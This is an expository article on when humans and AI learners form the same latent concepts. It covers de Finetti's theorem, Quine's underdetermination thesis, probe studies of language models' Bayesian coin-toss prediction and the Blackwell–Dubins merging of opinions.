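# Conditions under which human and AI learners converge on the same concepts

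## What it means for two learners to share a concept

In statistical terms, a concept is a variable that a learner never observes directly but uses to explain or predict what it does observe, such as temperature, another person's mood or the bias of a coin. Two learners, whether two people or a person and an AI system, might form different concepts from the same observations. Statisticians, philosophers of science and AI researchers have each studied the conditions under which learners form the same ones.

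The question matters for AI because people give instructions about values using words for things that nobody observes directly. For example, the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to weigh the values at stake when "avoiding harm". People infer harm, as they infer most of what they care about, which is the theme of Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020). If an AI's internal variable closest to harm differs from the human concept, the AI could follow the instruction faithfully and still miss what Anthropic meant.

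### The learner as a probability model

Suppose a learner watches someone toss a coin without knowing the coin's bias, the probability p that it lands heads. The tosses are observables because the learner can record them, and the bias is a latent variable, or latent for short. The learner's model consists of a probability for each value of the latent and, given each value, a probability for every sequence of tosses.

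The learner's probabilities before any data are its prior. Someone with no idea of the bias might use the uniform prior, which treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each value of p by the probability of the data under that value, then rescales the results to total one, which gives the posterior. After a single head, high values of p become more probable and low values less probable, and the learner's probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Brains and neural networks need not do this arithmetic, but the idealisation allows exact statements about agreement.

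Two further ideas are easier to see with fewer possible biases. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The latent is now which coin they drew.

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a variable in bits, where zero means certainty. One bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with even odds, so the learner begins with one bit of uncertainty about the coin. After one head, the learner gives probability 0.9 to the heads-heavy coin, and the entropy drops to 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. After a second head, it drops to about 0.1 bits.

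Before any toss, the second toss has probability 0.5 of landing heads. If the first lands heads, that rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the tosses are not independent. But once the learner knows which coin it is, the first toss gives no further information about the second. With the heads-heavy coin, the probability of heads is 0.9 whatever came before. The tosses are therefore conditionally independent given the latent, which is the coin's identity. They are related only through the latent, which is the main reason for putting one in a model.

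### A coin and an urn

A learner can predict just as well without the hidden bias. The standard example is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour, so each red draw makes later red draws more likely.

We can compare the urn with a coin whose bias p has a uniform prior, treating red as heads and black as tails. The probability of a sequence from the urn is a product of simple fractions, one for each draw, while the probability of a sequence from the coin is an average over every possible bias, computed as an integral over p from 0 to 1.

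| Sequence | Urn | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | ∫ p² dp = 1/3 |
| red, red, black | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | ∫ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 |
| black, red, red | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | ∫ (1 − p)p² dp = 1/12 |

The urn and the coin give the same probability for sequences of any length. For a sequence of n draws, k of them red, the numerators in the urn calculation are 1, 2, up to k for the red draws and 1, 2, up to n − k for the black draws, and the denominators run from 2 to n + 1. The product is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and the coin's integral has the same value. *Pólya's Urn Process*, a chapter of the online probability textbook *Random*, contains the general proof for other starting contents, where the matching coin needs a non-uniform prior.

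So no record of draws, however long, could favour one model over the other. Yet the coin model has a fixed bias that exists before the first toss and that the tosses reveal, while the urn model has no hidden quantity, since anyone who knows the starting contents and has watched the draws can list every ball. Random points out that a statistician could even define the process by the formula above without mentioning a bias. De Finetti's theorem, discussed in the next section, explains when a learner who did not start with a hidden parameter of this kind can use one.

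The equivalence holds only for passive observation. If someone places the coin heads up by hand, the next toss still has probability 1/2 of landing heads. But if someone deliberately picks the red ball from the urn and returns it with a second red one, the next draw has probability 2/3 of being red. Two learners can therefore agree on everything they have observed and still disagree about what would happen if they intervened.

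### Four kinds of agreement

The coin learner and the urn learner have predictive agreement, meaning they give the same probabilities to the observables. They lack translatability, which holds when one learner's latent is a function of the other's. After three reds, the urn learner is certain that the urn holds four red balls and one black. The coin learner, with the same data, still has a posterior spread over a wide range of biases, and inspecting those five balls would not narrow it.

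Entropy can measure how closely one learner's concepts translate into another's. In *Natural Latents*, a paper on when one learner can guarantee that another's model contains its concepts, the alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025) measure the entropy that remains in one latent once the value of the other is given. Zero means the translation is exact, and a small value means it is nearly exact. They had earlier tried the measure on real data in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), using a standard dataset of four measurements for each of about 150 irises. They ran a clustering program on the data twice from different starting points, and each run sorted the flowers into its own groups. The group labels had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, of which about 0.22 bits remained once the label from the other run was known. The labels therefore nearly translate, but this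 is about the easiest case one could choose because both runs used the same program and the same measurements. The result illustrates the measure better than it supports any claim about minds.

Learners with perfectly translatable latents can still hold different beliefs about the latent's value. Suppose Ada tracks a coin's probability of heads and Ben tracks its probability of tails, so each latent is one minus the other. Ada starts from a uniform prior. Ben has handled many coins and starts with the beliefs Ada would have after seeing ten heads and ten tails. After they watch three heads together, Ada gives the next toss a 0.8 probability of heads, while Ben gives it 0.56. They share a concept but disagree about both the coin's bias and the next toss, so the kinds of agreement do not form a hierarchy in which each level requires the one below.

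Learners can share concepts without agreeing on words. In a passage quoted in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagines swapping the terms "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. He says the new version contradicts the old one sentence by sentence, yet an ordinary person would call the difference terminological. Two physicists using different versions could share every latent and every probability and still misunderstand each other until one of them noticed the swap. The opposite failure, using the same word for different concepts, is harder to detect. If one speaker uses "dog" to mean dogs and another uses it to mean dogs except Labradors, they may apply the word to all the same animals for months, until they encounter a Labrador.

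### Quine's thesis

Quine regarded the swapped words as a trivial case. His serious claim, in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), is that theories can fit all possible observations equally well but posit different things behind them. Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, quotes a description of these posits as "alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways". The difference counts only if no reinterpretation of the terms would turn one theory into the other. Quine suspected that our whole system of the world has rivals of this sort but called the matter an open question.

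Johannesson has since proved the thesis for every consistent theory that posits infinitely many unobservable things and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. The proof treats theories as sets of sentences in formal logic. It shows that each such theory has a rival, but not that any learner would come to hold that rival.

Learners can choose among rivals that fit equally well. Bergström gives the example of general relativity with an added axiom of set theory that doesn't change its observable consequences. Bergström expects scientists to judge the enlarged theory worse, perhaps because it is less simple. A prior that favours simple models would lead a probabilistic learner to make the same kind of choice. But simplicity has no agreed measure, and it is hard to say whether a coin with a hidden bias is simpler than an urn that fills up.

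Bergström is also wary of reading too much into the fact that scientists usually settle on one theory. In one set of experiments, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light, which appears to move. They saw very different movements, but once they described what they saw aloud to one another, their reports converged on a group norm. Agreement among learners who talk to each other is weaker evidence that the world determined their concepts than agreement among learners who never met.

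### What children's word learning suggests

The ease with which people come to understand each other's words counts against Quine's thesis. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word has endless possible meanings, including dogs, mammals, Dalmatians, Max, spotted things, running things and the front half of a dog. Children still guess well from one or a few examples. In a 1978 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult pointed to a blue tray and an olive-green one and asked for "the chromium one". Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive colour after one or two such requests, and about half still remembered this about five weeks later.

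Wentworth and Lorell make a counting argument about how children learn words. Suppose a child's view at one moment contains a million bits. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no properties of such a view, so picking out one takes 2^1,000,000 bits of information. If each example supplied a few bits, the child would need far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Children learn a word from a handful of examples, so something must have narrowed the possible meanings before they heard it.

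Developmental psychologists have since made the feat look less impressive. *What does it take to learn a word?* (Samuelson and McMurray, 2017) reports that two-year-olds who pick the right object on hearing a new word perform at chance on the same words five minutes later, and it describes word learning as slow and gradual. Head-mounted cameras also show that a small child often has only one or two objects in view when a parent names something, which rules out some of the possible meanings. Learners still need to prefer some meanings over others, though. With something like 2^1,000,000 possible meanings, a thousand examples are far too few to single one out, and a child who sees only Max still has to choose between dogs, Dalmatians and spotted things.

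It is less clear what narrows the candidate meanings. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the set of possible word meanings must be small. A commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* replied that the set could be immense, provided that children and adults have similar priors over it. The child would then learn the adult's meaning because both find the same few candidates likely. Which account is right makes little practical difference for two humans, but it matters a great deal for a person and an AI, because an AI can learn from much of the same world without having inherited the human prior.

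## Exchangeability and the parameters it creates

A person and an AI with different priors may still have to use the same latent, provided they agree on which differences between observations are irrelevant. The simplest such agreement is that order is irrelevant. Most people who know nothing about a coin would give the sequences HHT, HTH and THH the same probability. Learners judge the tosses exchangeable if they give every sequence the same probability as each of its rearrangements.

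Exchangeability is a weaker judgement than independence. Someone unsure of a coin's bias who sees nine heads in ten tosses will expect another head, and will expect it just as strongly wherever the tail fell.

### De Finetti's theorem

In 1929 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence of tosses exchangeable must predict as if each toss came from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias p. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the modern statement. There is exactly one prior μ over the values of p such that every sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability

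P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p).

This is the average over possible biases from the coin and urn comparison, now weighted by μ. A learner who starts by assuming a hidden bias will have probabilities of this form. De Finetti showed that a learner who has judged only that order is irrelevant has them too, even without ever having thought about biases.

The proof starts with a long, finite run of N tosses. Suppose the learner finds out that s of them were heads, but not which ones. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of the s heads equally likely, so the first few tosses behave like draws without replacement from an urn of s red balls (heads) and N − s black ones (tails). With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the sequence HHT has probability 600/1000 × 599/999 × 400/998, or about 0.1442. With replacement, the probability would be 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144, the same as for a coin with bias 0.6.

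The difference between the two ways of drawing vanishes as N grows. The learner doesn't know s before the run, so it averages over the possible values. In the limit, the proportion s/N becomes p, and the learner's probabilities for s/N become the distribution μ. This μ is unique because the learner's probability for n heads in a row is the average of pⁿ under μ, and these averages for all n determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1.

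The proof also shows that p is the limiting frequency of heads, meaning the proportion of heads in the long run. A learner can therefore define p from observable outcomes alone. Even the urn learner of the previous section, whose model had no hidden quantity, must expect the proportion of red draws to settle at some limit and have a uniform prior over that limit.

### What two learners then share

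Suppose Ada and Ben both judge a coin's tosses exchangeable. They have the same parameter, the limiting frequency of heads, and any difference between their predictions comes from their priors over it. Ada starts with a uniform prior, while Ben is sure that the frequency is either 0.2 or 0.8 and considers the two equally likely. These are the two coin priors in *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a study of sequence prediction by transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. After three heads and a tail, in any order, Ada gives the next head a probability of 0.67 and Ben gives it 0.76.

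In *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (2010), the economist Dale Poirier describes such people as looking at the world through a "common parametric window" while agreeing to disagree about their priors. The next section covers the separate question of whether shared data then bring Ada and Ben into agreement.

De Finetti regarded the parameter as a useful fiction. Poirier points out that the theorem commits learners to believing that the frequency will settle, but does not guarantee that it will. If someone kept swapping the coin for one with a different bias, at ever longer intervals, the frequency could swing back and forth forever, and Ada and Ben would agree about a quantity that did not exist.

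Real learners may not have exact probabilities. De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009), in *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability*, instead consider people who rank bets and may leave some pairs unranked. They mainly require that the rankings be transitive and that a person be indifferent between a bet and any average of its reordered versions. Such a person would swap a bet that pays one unit if the first toss lands heads for one that pays the limiting frequency of heads. Under a further technical condition, the person also ranks one bet at least as high as another whenever every learner with exchangeable probabilities does. People who agree that the tosses are alike therefore still share the parameter, even without exact Bayesian arithmetic.

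### Finite sequences

The exact theorem needs a sequence that could go on forever. The statistician Persi Diaconis gave the standard counterexample for finite sequences, which amounts to drawing both balls without replacement from an urn that holds one red and one black. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture of coin tosses, each with probability p of red, the probability of two reds would be the average of p² over the prior. Two reds are impossible, so p would have to be 0 with certainty. But two blacks are also impossible, which would require p to be 1 with certainty, and no prior can satisfy both conditions.

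Drawing a red ball makes a second red less likely. This can't happen in a mixture of coins, where a red is evidence for a high p and so either raises the probability of another red or leaves it unchanged.

The problem shrinks as the exchangeable sequence containing the observations gets longer. Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980 that if k two-valued observations begin an exchangeable sequence of length n, some mixture of coin tosses matches the learner's probability for every event to within 2k/n. For observations of any kind, the gap is at most k(k − 1)/2n. With two draws from an urn of two balls, this second bound is 1/2, and no mixture does better, because any coin gives probability at least 1/2 to two balls of the same colour, which the urn never produces.

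In most practical cases the gap is tiny. If a doctor regards 100 patients as exchangeable members of a population of a million, and records only whether each recovered, the first bound is 0.0002. Treating the doctor as having a prior over a recovery rate is then almost exactly right, even though the population is finite.

### Other symmetries give other parameters

Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1955 to almost any kind of observation, apart from some exotic cases. The parameter is then a whole distribution. For people's heights, it would be the complete curve showing what share of people have each height. Poirier doubts that this is much use in practice, because it is hard to state a prior over all possible curves. To get down to a few numbers, such as a mean and a variance, a learner has to accept more symmetry than exchangeability. Poirier collects many results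 of this kind, including these:

| Outcomes the learner treats as equally likely | Resulting model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of heads and tails with the same number of heads | Coin tosses | Limiting frequency |
| Lists of measurements with the same mean and the same spread around it | Normal distribution | Mean and variance |
| Lists of positive measurements with the same total | Exponential distribution | Average |
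| Lists of heads and tails with the same first toss and the same number of each transition | Markov chain | Two transition probabilities |

Small differences in what learners treat as equally likely can have large effects. Suppose two learners record daily calls to a helpline and know only that two calls came over two days. One learner thinks each call was equally likely to come on either day, so the probability of one call on each day is 1/2. The other thinks the lists (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are equally likely, so the probability is 1/3. If they extend these judgements to any number of days and calls, the first learner models daily calls with a Poisson distribution and the second with a geometric one. Both can use the average number of calls per day as their parameter. But if they know the average is four, the first expects no calls on about 2% of days and the second on 20%.

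Markov chains arise when order matters a little. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next outcome depends only on the current one. The sequences HHTHTT and HTHHTT both begin with heads and contain one step from heads to heads, two from heads to tails, one from tails to heads and one from tails to tails. A learner who gives equal probability to any two sequences with the same first outcome and the same number of each kind of step judges the sequence partially exchangeable. Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1980 that this learner must predict as if from a Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities, provided the process keeps returning to its starting state. *Proof of the Diaconis--Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) settles their conjecture about processes that visit each state only finitely often.

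A learner who judges the tosses fully exchangeable has one parameter, the long-run frequency of heads. The Markov learner has two: the probability a of heads after heads, and the probability b of heads after tails. The Markov learner can compute the long-run frequency as b/(1 − a + b), but the first learner normally can't recover a and b from the frequency. For example, a frequency of 1/2 could come from a fair coin, with a = b = 1/2, or from strict alternation, with a = 0 and b = 1.

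Learners may also sort observations into kinds. Poirier's example is whether people find work after job training. A learner who is unwilling to treat all trainees as interchangeable might still treat the men as interchangeable with one another, and the women likewise. That learner has two limiting frequencies, one for each group, and a joint prior over them expresses how much evidence about one group should change expectations about the other.

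De Finetti discussed the choice of kinds in 1937, using the example of an insurer estimating the probability that someone will die within the year. The insurer could look at people of the same age and country, or at people of the same profession and town. De Finetti regarded both choices as plausible and the decision between them as subjective. Two insurers who chose differently would have different parameters, and neither could work out the other's from their own. De Castro and Al-Najjar observe that what one insurer treats as noise may be predictable to the other. Using narrower groups does not easily resolve the disagreement, because it leaves fewer cases from which to estimate each frequency.

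### Grue

People still have to make such choices if they treat observations as exchangeable whenever they know of no relevant difference. The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised an example in the 1950s that shows why. Call an emerald grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Bleen swaps the colors, so a bleen emerald is blue if someone examines it before that date and green otherwise.

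Suppose Ada judges emeralds exchangeable when she describes them as green or blue, and Ben does so when he describes them as grue or bleen. Ada has a uniform prior over the limiting frequency of green, and Ben has one over the limiting frequency of grue. The date when "grue" switches from meaning green to meaning blue falls between the second emerald and the third.

| Ada's description | Ben's description | Ada's probability | Ben's probability |
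|---|---|---|---|
| green, green, blue, blue | grue, grue, grue, grue | 1/30 | 1/5 |
| green, blue, green, blue | grue, bleen, bleen, grue | 1/30 | 1/30 |

For Ada, the second row only reorders the first, while for Ben it has a different number of grue emeralds. Suppose they instead examine 100 emeralds before the date and all are green. Ada gives probability 101/102 to the next one being green. If the next one is examined after the date, Ben gives the same probability to its being grue, and therefore blue. They have the same data and the same kind of prior, but each respects a symmetry defined in a different vocabulary.

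Ada's parameter determines Ben's, and vice versa. Only finitely many emeralds come before the date, so the limiting frequency of grue equals that of blue, which is one minus Ada's frequency of green. Ada and Ben disagree about how the early emeralds bear on the limiting frequency.

A follower of de Finetti can accept all this, since de Finetti never claimed that logic picks out which cases are similar. One could also reply that Ben needs more information than Ada, because a camera that records colour but not the date can sort green from blue, but not grue from bleen. Goodman answered such replies by arguing that the definitions are symmetrical, so someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need the date to define green. But a camera's sensor responds to light, whatever words its owner uses, and this gives simple learners a reason to start with green. A person or an AI that can also read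 a calendar could use either description, so the preference for green has to come from the learner's prior.

### Sequences with patterns

In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a reasonable person would not judge even coin tosses to be exchangeable. After 20 tosses that come up HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT, Schwarz expects heads next, because the outcomes may be following a pattern. After THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also has ten heads and ten tails, heads and tails seem equally likely. A learner who treats the tosses as exchangeable has to make the same prediction after both sequences.

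The argument needs only a slight openness to patterns. Suppose someone gives strict alternation a prior probability of one in a million, and otherwise assumes a coin with a uniform prior over its bias. The coin would produce those 20 alternating outcomes with a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. After seeing them, the person should be about 80% confident in the pattern and give heads a probability of about 0.9 on the next toss.

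The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey recommend weaker symmetries for such cases. The Markov learner can handle this one. With uniform priors over both transition probabilities, it gives heads a probability of 10/11 after seeing heads follow tails nine times out of nine. But it never learns the pattern in HHTHHTHHT, where heads follows heads half the time. Schwarz objects more generally that a reasonable person is unsure whether a sequence comes from a stable chance process, a Markov chain or a fixed rule, and that a mixture of all three has no useful symmetry.

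Schwarz then offers a repair in which the learner sets aside a finite list of patterns and considers what to expect if none of them holds. Those expectations can still be a mixture of coin tosses, so de Finetti's theorem supplies a parameter for the part of the learner's beliefs that concerns chance. Schwarz thinks a similar treatment would work for Markov chains.

The repair preserves the theorem but weakens the guarantee that two learners will agree, because they may have different lists. An AI that recognised the binary digits of π in a sequence could predict every digit, while a person who didn't recognise them would think the sequence looked like tosses of a fair coin.

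### Tests on language models

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding ones, without giving it a prior over coin biases. But if its probabilities for lists of coin tosses did not depend on the order of the tosses, de Finetti's theorem would justify describing it as a learner with such a prior.

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, applied this idea to the topics of documents, which depend much less on word order than grammar does. They generated 10,000 documents by mixing words from five artificial topics and trained a small transformer to predict the next word. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to recover each document's mixture of topics. The probe identified the main topic in 83% of documents in the easiest setting and 71% in the hardest, compared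 with 87% and 80% for a statistical model of the correct form.

A probe that used only a learned code for each word did slightly better than a probe on the transformer, so the transformer might only have been telling words apart. But probes did poorly on documents built from other topics, which suggests that the transformer had learned the topics it was trained on. On Wikipedia articles, a probe on GPT-2-large matched the main topic found by a conventional topic model 88.5% of the time, compared with 58% for a probe on an untrained network. Trained models evidently carry information about the latent variable that an exchangeable learner would use, but the probes could not establish that the models predict as such a learner would.

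Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether the models' predictions have the martingale property when they learn in context, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. Every exchangeable learner has this property, which means that imagining future data should not change a forecast on average. For example, a learner with a uniform prior who has seen one head gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. For the toss after that, the learner averages over the possible results of the next toss and gets 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4, which is again 2/3.

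Falck and colleagues showed 50 tosses of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to several models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 further tosses, models left that range more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also noted that the longer tests are demanding, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run.

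Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, later accepted that order affects a model's predictions and calculated the resulting loss of accuracy in bits. After 256 tosses, Qwen2.5-14B's predictions, blended with 1% of an even guess, were on average 0.011 bits per toss worse than a Bayesian reference. This is weak evidence that the model predicts as a Bayesian would, because after 256 tosses anyone who simply counts heads will predict almost as well as the reference. The results after four tosses are stronger evidence, because when the researchers averaged over different orders, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B was within about 0.01 bits of the Bayesian reference and far from the raw frequency.

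Chlon and colleagues also used a probe to recover the running counts of tosses and heads almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity. Those counts are all an exchangeable learner needs to remember. When the researchers copied a small part of this activity from one prompt into another with different counts, the model's prediction moved 85% to 88% of the way towards its prediction for the first prompt. Copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to use the counts as well as store them.

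Much of the remaining sensitivity to order comes from the labels that mark each token's position in a transformer's input. Resetting these labels for each example in Qwen2.5-7B cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21 and made predictions only slightly worse. On a control task in which the first example mattered, the same change raised the model's error more than fivefold. Small transformers trained without position labels were insensitive to order to within rounding error. But language models need position labels to process sentences, so they have to learn when order is irrelevant.

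How well they learn this seems to depend on the situation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers it had produced separately removed most of the drift. The researchers acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not guarantee it.

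In *BayesBench* (2026), models predicted 100 tosses, one at a time, for coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The benchmark compares each model with a learner who has a uniform prior, so some of these differences could come from a different prior rather than a failure to ignore order. Ben, who thinks the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, would also look overconfident by this standard.

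*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether models recognise when order matters. The study took models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments and shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. Shuffling made little difference in a task where people judged unrelated triplets of items, but it changed the predictions substantially in a task where people chose between earlier and later rewards and each offer depended on the previous answer. The fine-tuned models had learned the appropriate symmetry for each task from human data. This is encouraging, but shuffling trials tests only one kind of symmetry, and a model could pass while grouping the items quite differently from the people it imitates.

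## Merging of opinions from shared data

Two learners can share a parameter but start with very different priors over it. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that shared data will make the learners' forecasts converge if their priors are compatible in a particular sense. Bayesians often cite the theorem when critics complain that priors are subjective. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage suggested that this merging of opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective.

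### The theorem

The compatibility condition is absolute continuity. Ben's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to Ada's if he gives probability zero to every event that she gives probability zero. The condition also covers events that no finite record could settle, such as the frequency of heads approaching 0.3 in the long run.

The theorem measures disagreement by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two learners give to any one event. It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if one of them is certain of something the other rules out. After each observation, we compare Ada's and Ben's forecasts of the entire future. If Ben's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to Ada's, he must give probability one to the distance shrinking to zero. If hers are also absolutely continuous with respect to his, she must do the same.

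The condition can hold in only one direction. Suppose Ada has a uniform prior over all biases of a coin, while Ben has a uniform prior over biases below 1/2. Ben is certain that their opinions will merge. Ada gives this only an even chance, because if the bias is above 1/2, no data will ever convince Ben of it. The distance between their opinions always equals Ada's posterior probability that the bias is above 1/2, so it converges to either 0 or 1. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove more generally that, under an assumption weaker than absolute continuity, a learner must be certain that the distance will converge to either 0 or 1.

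Merging applies only to forecasts of observable data, so learners whose forecasts have merged can still disagree about a parameter if several of its values predict the same data.

### Why forecasts merge

*Merging of Opinions*, a free economics lecture from the QuantEcon project, gives a proof based on a single number, the likelihood ratio Zₙ. This is the probability that Ben's prior gave to the first n observations divided by the probability that Ada's prior gave to them. Zₙ starts at 1 and rises whenever Ben gave the latest observation a higher probability than Ada did.

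Ada expects no change in the ratio on average, which makes it a martingale by her lights. Suppose she gives heads probability a on the next toss and Ben gives it b. Heads would multiply the ratio by b/a, and tails would multiply it by (1 − b)/(1 − a). Her average of the two is

a × b/a + (1 − a) × (1 − b)/(1 − a) = b + (1 − b) = 1.

A martingale that cannot fall below zero must converge. If the ratio kept swinging between 1 and 2, someone could expect to profit from a fair bet by repeatedly buying at 1 and selling at 2, which is impossible. Ada is therefore certain that Zₙ approaches some limit Z. Absolute continuity guarantees that Ben's prior is Ada's reweighted by Z, so he gives more weight than she does to sequences where Z is high. Without absolute continuity, the ratio can fall to zero, and the limit no longer describes his beliefs.

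After n observations, Ben's forecasts are Ada's forecasts reweighted by Z/Zₙ. The distance between them works out as

dₙ = E[ |Z − Zₙ| given the data so far ] / 2Zₙ,

where E is Ada's expectation. The numerator is how far she expects the ratio still to move, and it shrinks to zero as the ratio settles. (Rare futures with an enormous ratio could keep this average high, so the full proof first caps the ratio and then raises the cap.) The denominator approaches 2Z, which is above zero with probability one according to Ben. The distance therefore goes to zero. Put less formally, if Ada and Ben still disagreed about the future, future data could still favour one of them, and the ratio would not have settled.

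The proof also assumes countable additivity, meaning that if no two events in an endless list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational choice do not require this. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that learners who satisfy those axioms and have compatible priors can disagree forever if their probabilities are not countably additive. Such learners may agree on the probability of every finite record and differ only about the infinite future, in which case no data can support one learner's view over the other's.

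### How quickly two coin learners merge

In QuantEcon's main example, a sceptic has the prior Beta(1,8) over a coin's bias and an optimist has the prior Beta(8,1). Someone who started with a uniform prior would hold the sceptic's beliefs after seeing seven tails and the optimist's after seeing seven heads. Before the first toss, the sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist gives it 8/9.

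QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin with bias 0.65, and the distance between the two forecasts fell from 0.99 to 0.23. By then the data were about 1/59 as probable under the sceptic's prior as under the optimist's. With more tosses, that ratio should settle near (0.35/0.65)⁷, or about 1/76.

After 600 tosses, the two learners' probabilities for the next toss differed by only about 0.01, but the distance between their forecasts was still 0.23. The distance is larger because the theorem compares forecasts of every event, including events about the long-run frequency. Each learner's posterior had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the difference of 0.01 between their averages was about half a standard deviation. The optimist's probability that the long-run frequency was above roughly 0.64 was about 23 percentage points higher than the sceptic's.

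The table shows how the two kinds of disagreement shrink when the coin has a bias of 0.65. The last column averages over the possible results of the tosses.

| Tosses | Difference on the next toss | Average distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.06 |

The distance falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many tosses, but it can fall more slowly. In a second simulation, QuantEcon drew 80 biases from the sceptic's prior and tossed a coin with each one. The mean distance was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. The distance fell most slowly for biases below 0.004, which the optimist had considered so improbable that it stayed large even after thousands of tails.

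Strictly speaking, the theorem covers the second simulation but not the first. Both learners give probability zero to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.65, or any other exact value, so a result that holds with probability one could still fail for every sequence with that frequency. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does cover the first simulation. After a large number n of tosses of a coin with a fixed bias p, the posterior will be close to a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency, with variance p(1 − p)/n, for any prior with a smooth, positive density around p. The sceptic's and optimist's posteriors both approach this same distribution, and so approach each other.

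### Weak merging

The sceptic and the optimist never merge with someone who knows that the bias is 0.65. That person is certain that the frequency of heads will approach 0.65, and the other two always give that event probability zero, so the distance stays at 1. Yet all three end up giving nearly the same probability of heads on the next toss. *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992) studies senses of merging that include this kind of agreement. Learners weakly merge if their forecasts of the next k observations converge for every fixed k.

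Weak merging can occur without full merging even when both learners' forecasts are definite. Suppose Ada expects every measurement in a series to come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while Ben expects the mth measurement to have mean 2/√m. Their forecasts of the next measurement converge because 2/√m shrinks to zero. But the evidence that separates them grows with the sum of the squared means, 4/1 + 4/2 + 4/3 + ..., which increases without limit, so the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1. If Ben's means were 2/m instead, the sum of the squares would be finite and the learners would merge fully. After 100 measurements, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future would be 0.08.

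In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky weaken the requirement again, asking only that near-term forecasts agree at all but a vanishing fraction of times. They find many cases where this happens without absolute continuity.

Near-term agreement, or weak merging, is enough for most practical purposes, but no learner can achieve it with every possible process. For any learner, we can define a sequence in which the next outcome is always the one the learner considers less likely. The learner gives each outcome that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, while someone who knew the rule would give it 1.

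### Priors that rule out merging

Merging also fails when learners are too certain. If one person is sure that a coin's bias is 0.30 and another is sure that it is 0.75, neither will ever change their mind. Their probabilities for the next toss always differ by 0.45, and the distance between their predictions for the whole future is always 1. Both consider every finite sequence of tosses possible, so no result could prove either of them wrong.

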